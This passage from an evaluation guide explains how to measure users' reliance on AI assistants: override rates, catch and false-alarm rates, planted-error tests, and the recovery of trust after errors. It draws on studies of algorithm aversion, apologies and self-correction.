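Yocco defines override frequency as "Handle it Myself" clicks divided by plans displayed, and proposes that a rate above 10% should trigger a review of the model. A team can tolerate some false alarms because the result is a review, not a shutdown. If users click the button on 5 of 40 plans, the rate is 12.5%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 26%. This is weak evidence of a problem, but reading those five plans takes less than an hour.

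The formula counts only outright rejections, so an assistant passes if users reject 8% of its plans and edit another 20%, even though they intervened in more than a quarter of them. Yocco also sets a target that accounts for edits, which is that users should accept more than 85% of plans unchanged, and a team should adopt both targets or neither.

A fixed threshold, such as 10%, is harder to defend. Claude Code's plans, 39% of which are rejected, would be under permanent review. Its permission prompts, 3% of which are refused, would never be reviewed, even though Anthropic worries about how carelessly people approve them. A change in the rate can also matter more than its level. If rejections of a scheduling assistant's proposals rise from 30 in 1,000 to 70 in 1,000, the increase is four percentage points, with a confidence interval of about two to six. That is a clear increase, but a 10%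 threshold would not flag it.

A better approach is to set a normal range for each type of task from its first few months of data and start a review when the rate goes above or below it. A sudden fall may mean that the plans have improved or that people have stopped reading them. Another of Yocco's measures, the extra time users spend on plans the assistant marks as uncertain, helps to distinguish the two. If users approve those plans as quickly as the rest, a low override rate is not good evidence that the plans are sound.

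Calling it a "model review" also implies that the model is the cause. Overrides can rise for reasons unrelated to the model, and engineers who start by adjusting it may spend weeks on the wrong problem.

### Finding out why the rate changed

There are five common causes of a change, and each leaves a different pattern in the log.

| Cause | What the log would show | A check |
|---|---|---|
| The model got better or worse | The rate moves within the same type of task and the same group of users | Keep a random share of users on the old version and compare |
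| The mix of tasks changed | The overall rate moves but the rate for each type of task doesn't | Recalculate with the old mix |
| Users gained experience | The rate differs between new and established users | Follow the same people over time |
| The interface changed | The rate jumps on the release date, often with the number of prompts per errand | Compare prompts per errand before and after |
| People prefer to do it themselves | Overrides cluster in certain tasks or people, however good the plan | Compare what the user then did with what the assistant had proposed |

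A change in the mix of tasks is the easiest cause to overlook. In January, users reject 5% of an assistant's 800 scheduling proposals and 25% of its 200 flight plans, for an overall rate of 9% (90 of 1,000). In February, the assistant shows 500 of each and users reject the same percentages, but the overall rate rises to 15% (150 of 1,000), which meets Yocco's trigger. To remove the effect, the analyst applies January's mix to February's rates: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. This equals January's overall rate, so the assistant is no worse than before.

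An overall override rate can hide large differences between groups of users. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines alerts that warn clinicians when a patient's genes may make certain anti-inflammatory painkillers riskier. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. But emergency staff overrode only 3 of 75 alerts (4%), while rheumatologists overrode 64 of 112 (57%).

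The patient's history appears to matter even more. When a patient had taken such a drug before, clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts. Subtracting those cases from the totals leaves 37 overrides in 949 alerts, or about 4%, for other patients. Rheumatologists probably see many patients who already take these painkillers, which could explain much of their high rate. Changing the alert's wording for patients who have tolerated the drug for years would be more useful than training rheumatologists, which a hospital might have chosen if it had compared only departments.

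Each further split leaves fewer cases in each group, so a team should choose its breakdowns before looking at the results and report the number of cases beside each rate. If an AI model sorts the overrides by reason, it needs a category for cases with no apparent problem. Anthropic found that when its system has to name a fault in every conversation, it reports one even if the fault is tiny.

Preference is the hardest cause to identify, because taking over by preference looks the same as rejecting a bad plan. The user's next action is more informative. If 60 travellers click "Handle it Myself" and 20 of them then book the flight the assistant had proposed, those 20 probably didn't object to the flight. They may have wanted to pick a seat, use a voucher or see the price on the airline's own page, and a better model wouldn't have changed that.

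## Were users right to accept or override?

An override rate shows how often users disagreed with the assistant, but in some of those cases the assistant was right. To judge users' decisions, an evaluator has to check whether each recommendation was right and compare that with what the user did.

Suppose two groups of users each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and each group overrides 100. Group A overrides 80 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones. Group B overrides 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones.

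| | Assistant right (900) | Assistant wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | Appropriate reliance: A 880, B 810 | Over-reliance: A 20, B 90 |
| User overrides | Under-reliance: A 20, B 90 | Justified override: A 80, B 10 |

Both groups override 10% of recommendations, but group A accepts 20 wrong ones and group B accepts 90. If every recommendation is a yes-or-no answer, overriding a wrong one produces the right one. Group A then makes 960 right decisions and group B makes 820, compared with 900 if they had accepted every recommendation. Group B's overrides are no better than chance, because it rejected 10% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, as rejecting one in ten at random would do on average.

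*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that an override rate is a poor measure of decision quality. If an assistant is right 7 times out of 10 and the user overrides 3 of the 10 recommendations, the final accuracy can be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on which three the user overrides.

Filling in the table means auditing accepted recommendations as well as overrides, because the 20 errors that got past group A are all among the recommendations it accepted. Some reports publish only totals. For yes-or-no decisions, the equations that Schoeffer and colleagues use make it possible to work out the cells:

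right recommendations accepted = (final accuracy + assistant's accuracy + acceptance rate − 100%) ÷ 2

For group A, this gives (96% + 90% + 90% − 100%) ÷ 2 = 88%, or 880 recommendations. The other three cells follow by subtraction.

### Spotting errors versus rejecting more

Two rates summarise the table. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that users override, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right ones they override. Group A has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. Group B has a rate of 10% for both.

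Users can have a high catch rate without being able to recognise errors. Suppose the company warns group B that the assistant makes mistakes, and the group starts rejecting half of all recommendations, right and wrong alike. Its catch rate rises from 10% to 50%, but it now also rejects 450 right recommendations. The warning has made the group more ready to reject recommendations without improving its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

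The simplest measure of sensitivity is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Lee (2026) calls this difference the "reliance slope" in *From Accuracy to Readiness*. It is about 78 percentage points for group A and zero for group B, before and after the warning.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates the two more thoroughly:

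sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

reluctance to reject: *c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Group A has a *d′* of about 2.9. In group B, *d′* is zero both before and after the warning, while *c* falls from 1.28 to 0. The simple difference can mislead when one group rejects much more than another. A user who catches 50% of errors with 16% false alarms has about the same *d′* as one who catches 16% with 2% false alarms, though the differences are 34 and 14 points. However, *d′* assumes that users' impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and it is undefined when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

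How readily users should reject a suggestion depends on the harm done by accepting a bad one and by rejecting a good one. If taking a bad flight wastes two hours of a traveller's time and finding another takes five minutes, rejecting saves time on average whenever the chance of a bad flight exceeds 5 ÷ 120, or about 4%. A traveller who rejects many good flights may therefore be acting sensibly.

Final accuracy can't replace these measures either. In a hypothetical case from Schoeffer and colleagues, the assistant is right 70% of the time, and two kinds of explanation each raise users' accuracy from 50% to 60%. Users accept only 30% of the recommendations and catch every error with one kind, but accept 90% and catch no errors with the other.

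### When users answer first

A user who accepts a right recommendation may have reached the same answer without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask users to decide, show them the advice, and let them decide again. They define two measures:

relative AI reliance = cases where the user switched from a wrong answer to the assistant's right one ÷ all cases where the user was wrong at first and the assistant was right

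relative self-reliance = cases where the user kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the user was right at first and the assistant was wrong

Suppose users answer 1,000 questions this way, with these results:

| User's first answer | Assistant's answer | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong | Right | 100 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 20 |
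| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 60% (60 out of 100), and relative self-reliance is 40% (20 out of 50). Users accepted 860 of the 900 right recommendations (96%), but in 800 of those cases they had already given the same answer. An evaluator without the first answers would see only the 96% and might conclude that users recognised good advice. Users finished with 880 right answers, more than the 850 they started with but fewer than the assistant's 900.

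Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw which words had influenced it. Highlighting the words raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 72% without highlighting and 69% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. An overall acceptance rate would not have shown that participants mostly under-relied on the AI, keeping their own wrong answers in over 60% of the cases where it could have corrected them. Under-relying lowered their scores little, since following all the advice would have scored 50%, and their first answers were right about 55% of the time.

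Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people asked to answer first may cling to their answer, and that many real decisions include no independent human answer. The measures also use only part of the data. In the example, relative self-reliance is calculated from 50 of the 1,000 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 28% to 54%.

People who delegate an errand to an agent rarely work out their own answer first, because they delegate to avoid that work. A team can ask a small random sample of users to choose before they see the recommendation, and check whether asking changes how often they accept it. The team can also use a comparison group that works without the assistant, which shows how often people would have been right anyway, but not whose answers the advice changed. If neither is practical, the team can report the catch rate and false-alarm rate from the two-by-two table, but should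 describe them as rates of agreement because they don't show whether the assistant changed anyone's mind.

### Scoring the assistant's influence

An evaluator can also use first answers to count how often the assistant helped and how often it did harm. Lee calls a change from wrong to right "AI-help" and a change from right to wrong "AI-harm". In the example, the assistant helped in 60 cases and harmed in 30, for a net gain of 30 right answers. Lee also counts avoidable errors, where the final answer was wrong although either the user or the assistant had been right. Of the 70 in the example, 40 came from ignoring good advice and 30 from following bad advice. Lee offers the measures as a starting point that still needs testing in different fields.

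*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied a larger set of scores to four medical studies with 330 clinicians, who gave a diagnosis before and after seeing AI advice. Final diagnoses matched the AI's in 71% to 81% of cases. The 71% came from a study of knee scans, in which radiologists agreed with the AI no more after seeing its advice than before, once the researchers had adjusted for chance. That figure is therefore not evidence that the AI influenced them.

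Their main score, "appropriate influence", is harder to interpret. It compares the share of appropriate responses with the share expected by chance:

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − observed share) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no better than chance. The four studies scored between −0.59 and 0.04. These scores suggest that the AI was useless or worse, even though AI advice halved the odds of an error in the study of spinal X-rays, which scored −0.22. The scoring rule may explain this. When the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the response counts as appropriate only if the clinician becomes more confident, so a radiologist who was already sure and right lowers the score. Counts of help and harm are easier to check and to explain to people who don't know the formula.

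### Running a planted-error test

In ordinary use, serious errors may be too rare to measure how well users catch them. A planted-error test solves this by showing users known mistakes under safe conditions. One way to run it is as follows:

1. Collect mistakes the assistant has actually made, for instance from an audit, and include some that are hard to spot. Write down in advance what will count as catching each one.
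2. Prepare a correct version of every flawed item, identical except for the mistake. Decide at random which version each participant sees. The correct versions supply the false-alarm rate.
3. Spread the errors at random through the session, including late in it, when participants may be tired.
4. Make sure that nothing happens if a participant accepts an error. The "Proceed" button should look normal but send no message, make no payment and delete no file.
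5. Obtain an ethics review and the participants' consent. The consent form can say that the assistant may make mistakes and that the researchers will explain the full purpose afterwards.
6. Record each decision, the time it took and the reason for any override. A traveller who rejects a plan because they dislike the airline hasn't noticed that it has the wrong date.
7. At the end, point out every planted error and show each one again to the participants who missed it. Those who recognise it now probably weren't paying attention, while those who still see nothing wrong lacked the knowledge to catch it.

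Planting errors in people's real work is riskier, since an employee might forward a false figure before anyone corrects it. A team should limit such tests to actions the software can hold back. It should also keep individual results from managers, or employees will start looking for planted errors and the test will no longer show how they normally work.

Researchers can instead select mistakes that the AI made naturally. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from an AI that was wrong on 8 of 40 cases, while a control group worked alone. The AI's stated confidence was suitably low for half of its errors and misleadingly high for the other half. This let the researchers distinguish participants who noticed errors from those who just followed the confidence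 figure. Natural errors are also more realistic, because they come with whatever plausible reasoning the AI produced, whereas an inserted mistake may clash with the text around it.

The frequency of errors also matters. The AI was wrong in 20% of the cases in this study and 50% in the hotel-review study, and people who see that many errors are probably more suspicious than they would be at work. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people over-relied on a highly skilled AI agent and under-relied on a less skilled one. A catch rate measured with frequent errors may therefore overstate how reliably users would catch the mistakes of an assistant that rarely fails.

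### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic planted only one error per person. In 2026 a research vendor ran the test for the company with 1,053 paid testers, who did programming work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

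Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. Testers caught it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that a permission prompt can be a weak safeguard, especially in long sessions. But some of the decline may be due to differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been the hastier workers. The test also doesn't show how people would treat their own files. They might be more careful than paid testers in a practice environment, or less careful because nobody is evaluating them.

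Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they did so about 3% of the time, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in ordinary use, then they refused dangerous prompts only about 11 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Anthropic also does not report how many testers would have recognised the danger if they had read carefully, so the result does not separate inattention from lack of knowledge.

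The company published the test while promoting an automated alternative to manual approval, so an independent repetition would be useful. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the gap between it and the testers is too large for chance to explain. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so having them review every prompt as well would have added almost nothing for this kind of command.

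### Explanations and confidence scores

A natural remedy for missed errors is to show people more about the recommendation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations and probabilities on university students paid for each right answer. In both main experiments, each participant saw ten AI answers, four of them wrong. The researchers measured "error recovery", the share of wrong AI answers that the participant replaced with the right one. This is stricter than a catch rate, because someone can reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.

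In one experiment, 100 participants solved visual puzzles with eight possible answers. Those who saw the AI's written explanation recovered from 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probability it gave each option. The difference in recovery across all four kinds of AI support was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). With 20 people per group and four AI errors per person, the experiment was too small to show whether probabilities help. Participants who failed to recover weren't necessarily gullible, since people working without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles.

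The explanation group accepted more of the AI's right answers, 84.2% compared with 75.8%. Which group is more accurate overall therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the experiment, the AI was right 60% of the time, and the probability group was more accurate, 60.5% to 57%. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, the explanation group would be more accurate, about 81% to 74%. A team that compares designs in a planted-error test should recalculate overall accuracy using the assistant's real error rate before choosing one.

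Results were quite different when 80 other participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors recovered | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

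The group that saw the AI's explanations did best on every measure and was the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Even so, it failed to correct more than half of the errors. The evidence is firmer for accuracy than for recovery. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both, which may be a copying mistake, and they support only the accuracy result with comparisons between individual groups.

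An argument in words may be easier to check against a logic question than against a pattern of shapes. The AI's probabilities were also less useful for the logic questions, because it often gave a wrong answer a very high probability. But the experiments used different AI models as well as different tasks, so we can't tell from them which of these factors mattered.

Asking people how confident they are cannot replace testing them on errors. In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 participants solved puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. An explanation then made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were slightly more confident when the AI's advice was right, but the gap was at most about 0.2 points on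 a seven-point scale, far too small to identify which decisions were mistaken.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

All these measures require someone to decide whether the assistant was right. This was simple for the hotel reviews, because researchers had commissioned the fake ones, but other tasks have no such record. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of people labelling news with AI help, participants matched the reference labels only about half the time, both before and after seeing the AI's prediction. Their confidence rose from 5.3 to 5.8 out of 7. If the labels are sound, the participants were overconfident, but if reasonable people could label the same news differently, some of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable.

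Even a few wrong labels can distort a catch rate. Suppose an expert reviews group A's 1,000 recommendations and misjudges 5% of them at random. The expert marks 45 of the 900 right recommendations as wrong and 5 of the 100 wrong ones as right, so 140 are marked as wrong. Group A overrode about 77 of these, so its catch rate appears to be 55% when it is 80%. The distortion is worse when the assistant makes fewer errors, because mislabeled right answers make up more of the supposed errors.

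At least two experts should judge each case independently, using only the information available at the time and without seeing what the user decided. If they still disagree after discussing a case, the team can mark it as disputed and calculate the results both ways. Suppose the experts agree that the assistant was wrong in 60 of 100 overrides and right in 25, but remain split on 15. Then between 60% and 75% of the overrides were justified. A wide range may mean that the task has several acceptable answers, in which case it is better to ask whether the recommendation was acceptable than whether it was right.

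Expert review is expensive, and the outcomes of some decisions aren't known for months. Lee suggests checking a sample, or using indirect signs such as how often users disagree with the assistant or refer a case to someone else. These signs can help a team choose which cases to review first, but they can't be used to fill in the two-by-two table, because a disagreement doesn't show who was right. Planted errors avoid most disputes about who was right because the team knows what it changed, but they cover only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to include.

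## Trust after an error: measuring the drop and the recovery

An error can change how someone uses an assistant long after they have repaired the damage. A traveller whose assistant once booked the wrong date may check every later booking, go back to booking by hand, or carry on as before. To measure the effect, a team needs to know what the traveller did before the error, just after it and some time later, and what similar travellers who experienced no error did over the same period.

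### Following users through an error

1. Identify errors that the user noticed. The best evidence is an undo with the reason "the assistant was wrong", a correction in chat or a complaint. An audit will find more errors, but nobody loses trust over a mistake they don't know about.
2. Take a baseline from a fixed number of tasks before the error, such as the last 20.
3. Measure the low point over a period chosen in advance, such as the first five tasks after the user noticed. Picking each user's worst period would exaggerate both the drop and the recovery, because behaviour varies by chance and an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one.
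4. Follow the user for a fixed number of later tasks, such as 20, and measure the later level over the last five. Tasks are a better unit than days because someone who uses the assistant once a month has had little chance to see it work well again. There should also be a time limit, after which a user who has stopped counts as having left.
5. Compare these users with others who met no error but had similar tasks, experience and past use. Start the comparison users' follow-up after the same number of tasks.

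An experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows why step 1 matters. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In all of the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt about 95% sure of.

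When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave in to a model that had always been right and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, 38% gave in to the model that had always been right and 48% to the one that had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Users who keep relying on an assistant after an error may therefore do so only because they never learned of the error.

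### Ratings and behaviour

Trust questionnaires vary in length and content. *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021) used 11 items about an agent's competence, goodwill and honesty. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) combined a trustworthiness questionnaire with a 100-point rating of overall trust and a seven-point question about willingness to use the same adviser again.

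A single trust score may not show which kind of trust has fallen. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study of robots, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that competence errors affected trust in the robot's performance, while integrity breaches did more harm to moral trust. Likewise, a traveller may think an assistant is good at booking flights but resent that it shared their itinerary without asking.

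Behaviour needs at least three separate measures:

- Checking is the share of outputs the user reviews, and how long they spend on them.
- Delegating is the share of suitable tasks the user hands over, in each autonomy mode.
- Leaving is the share of users who stop using the assistant within the time limit.

A user may delegate as much as before but check everything, so a count of delegated tasks alone misses the change. Ratings can't replace measures of behavior. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, 128 students received no feedback. They rated the always-wrong model as wrong somewhat more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But on the final question, 89% and 90% gave in to the model, so the suspicion had no visible effect on what they did.

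Kox and colleagues similarly found that the wording of an apology affected trust ratings but not people's stated willingness to follow the next advice. Since asking about trust may make people more cautious, a team can send the questionnaire to a random half of users and check whether the two halves behave differently.

### The recovery formula

Recovery is the share of the drop that the user has regained:

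recovery = (later level − low point) ÷ (baseline − low point)

Suppose users let an assistant handle 60% of their tasks without reviewing the result. After an error that share falls to 35%, and 20 tasks later it has risen to 50%. Recovery is (50 − 35) ÷ (60 − 35), or 60% of the drop.

The recovery percentage doesn't show how large the drop was. A fall from 60% to 58% followed by a rise to 59.5% is a 75% recovery, even though the level barely changed. A report should therefore include all three levels. When the drop is small, chance variation can also produce extreme percentages, so it is safer to calculate recovery from group averages than to average each user's recovery.

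The formula also assumes that nothing else would have changed. In the example, the comparison users might have delegated more as they gained experience:

| Share of tasks delegated without review | Before | First five tasks after | Tasks 16–20 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who noticed an error | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| Similar users who met no error | 60% | 62% | 66% |

The gap between the groups shrinks from 27 percentage points to 16, which means that users have closed only 41% of it.

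The choice of baseline can matter just as much. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a delivery robot started at 65.3, rose to 76.5 after a success, fell after a failure and reached 65.6 after the robot apologised with a sad face. The study reports a 44% repair relative to the peak of 76.5, but recovery would be complete if measured against the first rating. A team that uses a longer baseline, such as the last 20 tasks, is less likely to mistake a brief high for the user's normal level.

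### When users leave

The 50% in the example may include only users who stayed. If a fifth of the users quit after the low point, they now delegate nothing to the assistant, so the average over everyone is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Recovery is then (40 − 35) ÷ (60 − 35), or 20% instead of 60%.

The average also changes because the users who quit are no longer counted in it. If the 20% who quit were delegating only 15% of their tasks at the low point, the others were delegating 40%, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 40% = 35%. The remaining users therefore rose by only 10 points, from 40% to 50%. The other five points of the apparent rise from 35% to 50% come from the departure of the least trusting users.

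Some people would have left anyway, because they changed jobs or stopped travelling. The team should count leavers as zero in the comparison group too, so that ordinary departures lower both averages. Zero makes sense for delegation but not for a trust rating, since someone who has left may still think the assistant is fairly reliable. For ratings, the team can report how many people didn't answer and try to survey a sample of them.

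### How much trust should return

Full recovery is the right aim only if the assistant deserves as much trust as before. A simple model shows how much one error should matter. Assume that the user starts with a uniform prior, meaning that before seeing any work they consider every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Their estimate after some experience should then be:

estimated reliability = (successes + 1) ÷ (tasks + 2)

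After 19 successes, the estimate is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. One failure lowers it to 20 ÷ 22, or about 91%, and a second failure in a row would lower it to 87%. After a single failure, it takes 20 successes in a row to bring the estimate back to its previous level.

The model treats all tasks as alike and the assistant as unchanging. In practice, a mistake with time zones is a reason to doubt other bookings across time zones, but hardly a reason to doubt messages to hotels. If the company has since released a new version, the assistant's past successes and errors are both weaker evidence of how it will perform.

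Behaviour can reasonably change much more than the estimate of the assistant's reliability does. Suppose checking a booking takes two minutes and always reveals an error, while an unchecked error loses the traveller 30 minutes. Before the failure, not checking loses an average of 1.4 minutes per booking (30 ÷ 21), so checking isn't worth the time. After the failure, the average loss rises to 2.7 minutes (30 × 2 ÷ 22), so checking is worthwhile. A traveller could therefore sensibly go from checking nothing to checking everything after estimated reliability falls by only four percentage points. When an error would be more serious, a smaller chance of a repeat is enough to justify checking.

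The target for recovery should therefore depend on whether the fault remains. Users have good reason to return to their old habits if engineers have corrected the fault and tests confirm this, but otherwise a full recovery in trust is a warning sign. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust ratings for a robot that helps people bathe fell when it began making mistakes, then returned almost to their starting level although the mistakes continued. The researchers were unsure why, but suggest that people may not have found the errors very serious.

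### Algorithm aversion and later tests of it

People can also lose too much trust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than a person.

In their first study, 361 people used data from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. They then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts and how each turned out. According to *An example data analysis*, which recalculates the results from the published data, 116 of the 181 people who hadn't seen the model's results chose it (64%), compared with 44 of the 180 who had (24%). The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, and their own only $1.38.

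Participants were reacting to an imperfect record rather than a single error. The model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, so anyone who had expected near-perfection was right to lose some confidence. But people's own forecasts were off by about 27, and seeing those mistakes made them no less willing to use their own forecasts. Participants made the choice only once, so the study measures a drop in trust but not a recovery.

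Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the finding with a different task, predicting how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They used a large sample of 1,036 people because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. The effect held up, even among participants who had seen the model outperform them. However, another 187 people left before making the key choice. Those who saw forecasts first had a longer task than the control group, so drop-out rates may well have differed between groups.

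Later work has been less consistent. In 2023, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, followed 87 people through ten forecasts of a river's water level. Half believed that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from a human expert, though the numbers were the same. The first piece of advice was badly wrong and the other nine were good. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

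weight of advice = |final forecast − initial forecast| ÷ |advice − initial forecast|

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. After the bad advice, the weight changed by about the same amount in both groups. By the last round, it had risen by roughly 0.3 more for the algorithm than for the expert. This doesn't fit well with a lasting aversion to algorithms, but the sample was small. The 95% interval for the difference in the immediate change runs from about −0.26 to 0.28, which is wide enough to include a much larger drop for the algorithm than for the expert. Everyone saw the same early error, so the experiment also doesn't show how much the error reduced trust.

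With language models, people may be more likely to trust too much. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, people adopted a language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. A good record also helped the model more than it helped the human. The human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less fluently, so the gap may partly reflect fluency rather than attitudes to people and machines. Still, the result suggests that a team shouldn't assume its users will abandon an AI assistant after one mistake.

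People may avoid algorithms that err partly because they believe algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found evidence of this belief in seven studies. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five more studies, with 1,167 participants, in which people used algorithms more when a label described them as learning. Such a label is fair only if the assistant does improve, because otherwise it raises reliance without giving users a reason for it. Another remedy is to give users some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

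### Confidently wrong answers

An error may reduce trust more when the assistant has expressed great confidence. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, using a simulated question-answering system. Each participant saw 60 answers, each with a confidence figure. For each answer, they judged whether it was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement, and then learned the result. A control group saw reliable confidence figures throughout. Other participants saw a run of confidently wrong answers after the tenth question, then reliable figures again.

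| Confidently wrong answers | Estimated change in bets after the errors | Average bet after question 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | −0.5 cents (not significant) | 6.4 cents |
| 3 | −0.8 cents | 5.9 cents |
| 5 | −1.4 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 9 | −0.9 cents | 5.8 cents |

One error had little clear effect, while five lowered bets for the rest of the session. This fits the idea that repeated errors deserve a stronger response. Going beyond five errors didn't lower bets further, but errors did reduce average earnings, from $2.07 with none to $1.58 with five and $1.18 with nine.

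The bets measure trust indirectly. People could bet heavily that the system was wrong, so a low bet means they were unsure whether it was right. After five errors, people judged about 90% of the later answers correctly, close to the control group's 92%, but they kept betting less. They had largely regained their ability to judge the system but not their willingness to act on that judgment, and a questionnaire about trust alone might have missed the difference.

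Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested right answers given with low confidence. These lowered users' bets, but less than confident errors did. An assistant that hedges every answer would still lose some trust, so the best way to protect trust is to give a confidence figure that matches how often the assistant is right.

### Apologies, explanations and corrections

Kox and colleagues tested apologies with 66 people, mostly students, in a military video game. A robot teammate told players whether enemies were near. Its first report was correct, but then it missed an enemy, who confronted the player. The robot admitted that its advice had been wrong. Depending on the group, it also explained why, said it was "really sorry", did both or did neither.

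Average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 4.44 after the message, recovering 41% of the loss. It rose most clearly in the group that received both an explanation and an expression of regret. But that group had reported unusually low trust before the apology, although the robot had treated every group identically until then, and it still ended with lower trust than the group that received neither. With only 14 to 18 people per group, it is hard to tell whether the apology helped or an unusually low average just moved back toward normal.

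Reviews of research on robots report mixed evidence on repairing trust. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an explanation combined with an apology as among the most effective repairs. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as errors accumulate, and that a broken promise leaves trust lower than a simpler repair would have. An assistant that writes "this won't happen again" after every mistake therefore risks losing more trust, especially if nobody has fixed the cause.

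In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies from a language model chatbot in short fictional chats. People generally preferred an apology that explained the error over a bare "I'm sorry" or one that expressed sympathy. After a biased answer they preferred the sympathetic apology, and after an invented citation they had no clear preference. In every chat, someone else had noticed the error and the chatbot then corrected it successfully. The results can help with wording an apology, but they don't show whether it would make anyone trust or use the chatbot more.

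*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested whether trust in a chatbot depends on who corrects its error. A chatbot called Drew made friendly small talk with 120 people and told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Either Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry later corrected the statement. All three corrected people's beliefs about equally well, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did.

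Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. Their data support only the weaker claim that it left Drew with more credibility than outside correction did. Nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before the error, and no group met an error-free Drew, so all three groups may have lost trust. Still, an assistant that finds its own mistake should probably report it before someone else does. Reporting it also helps users who would never have noticed the mistake, even if their trust falls as a result.

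### Can an error leave more trust than no error?

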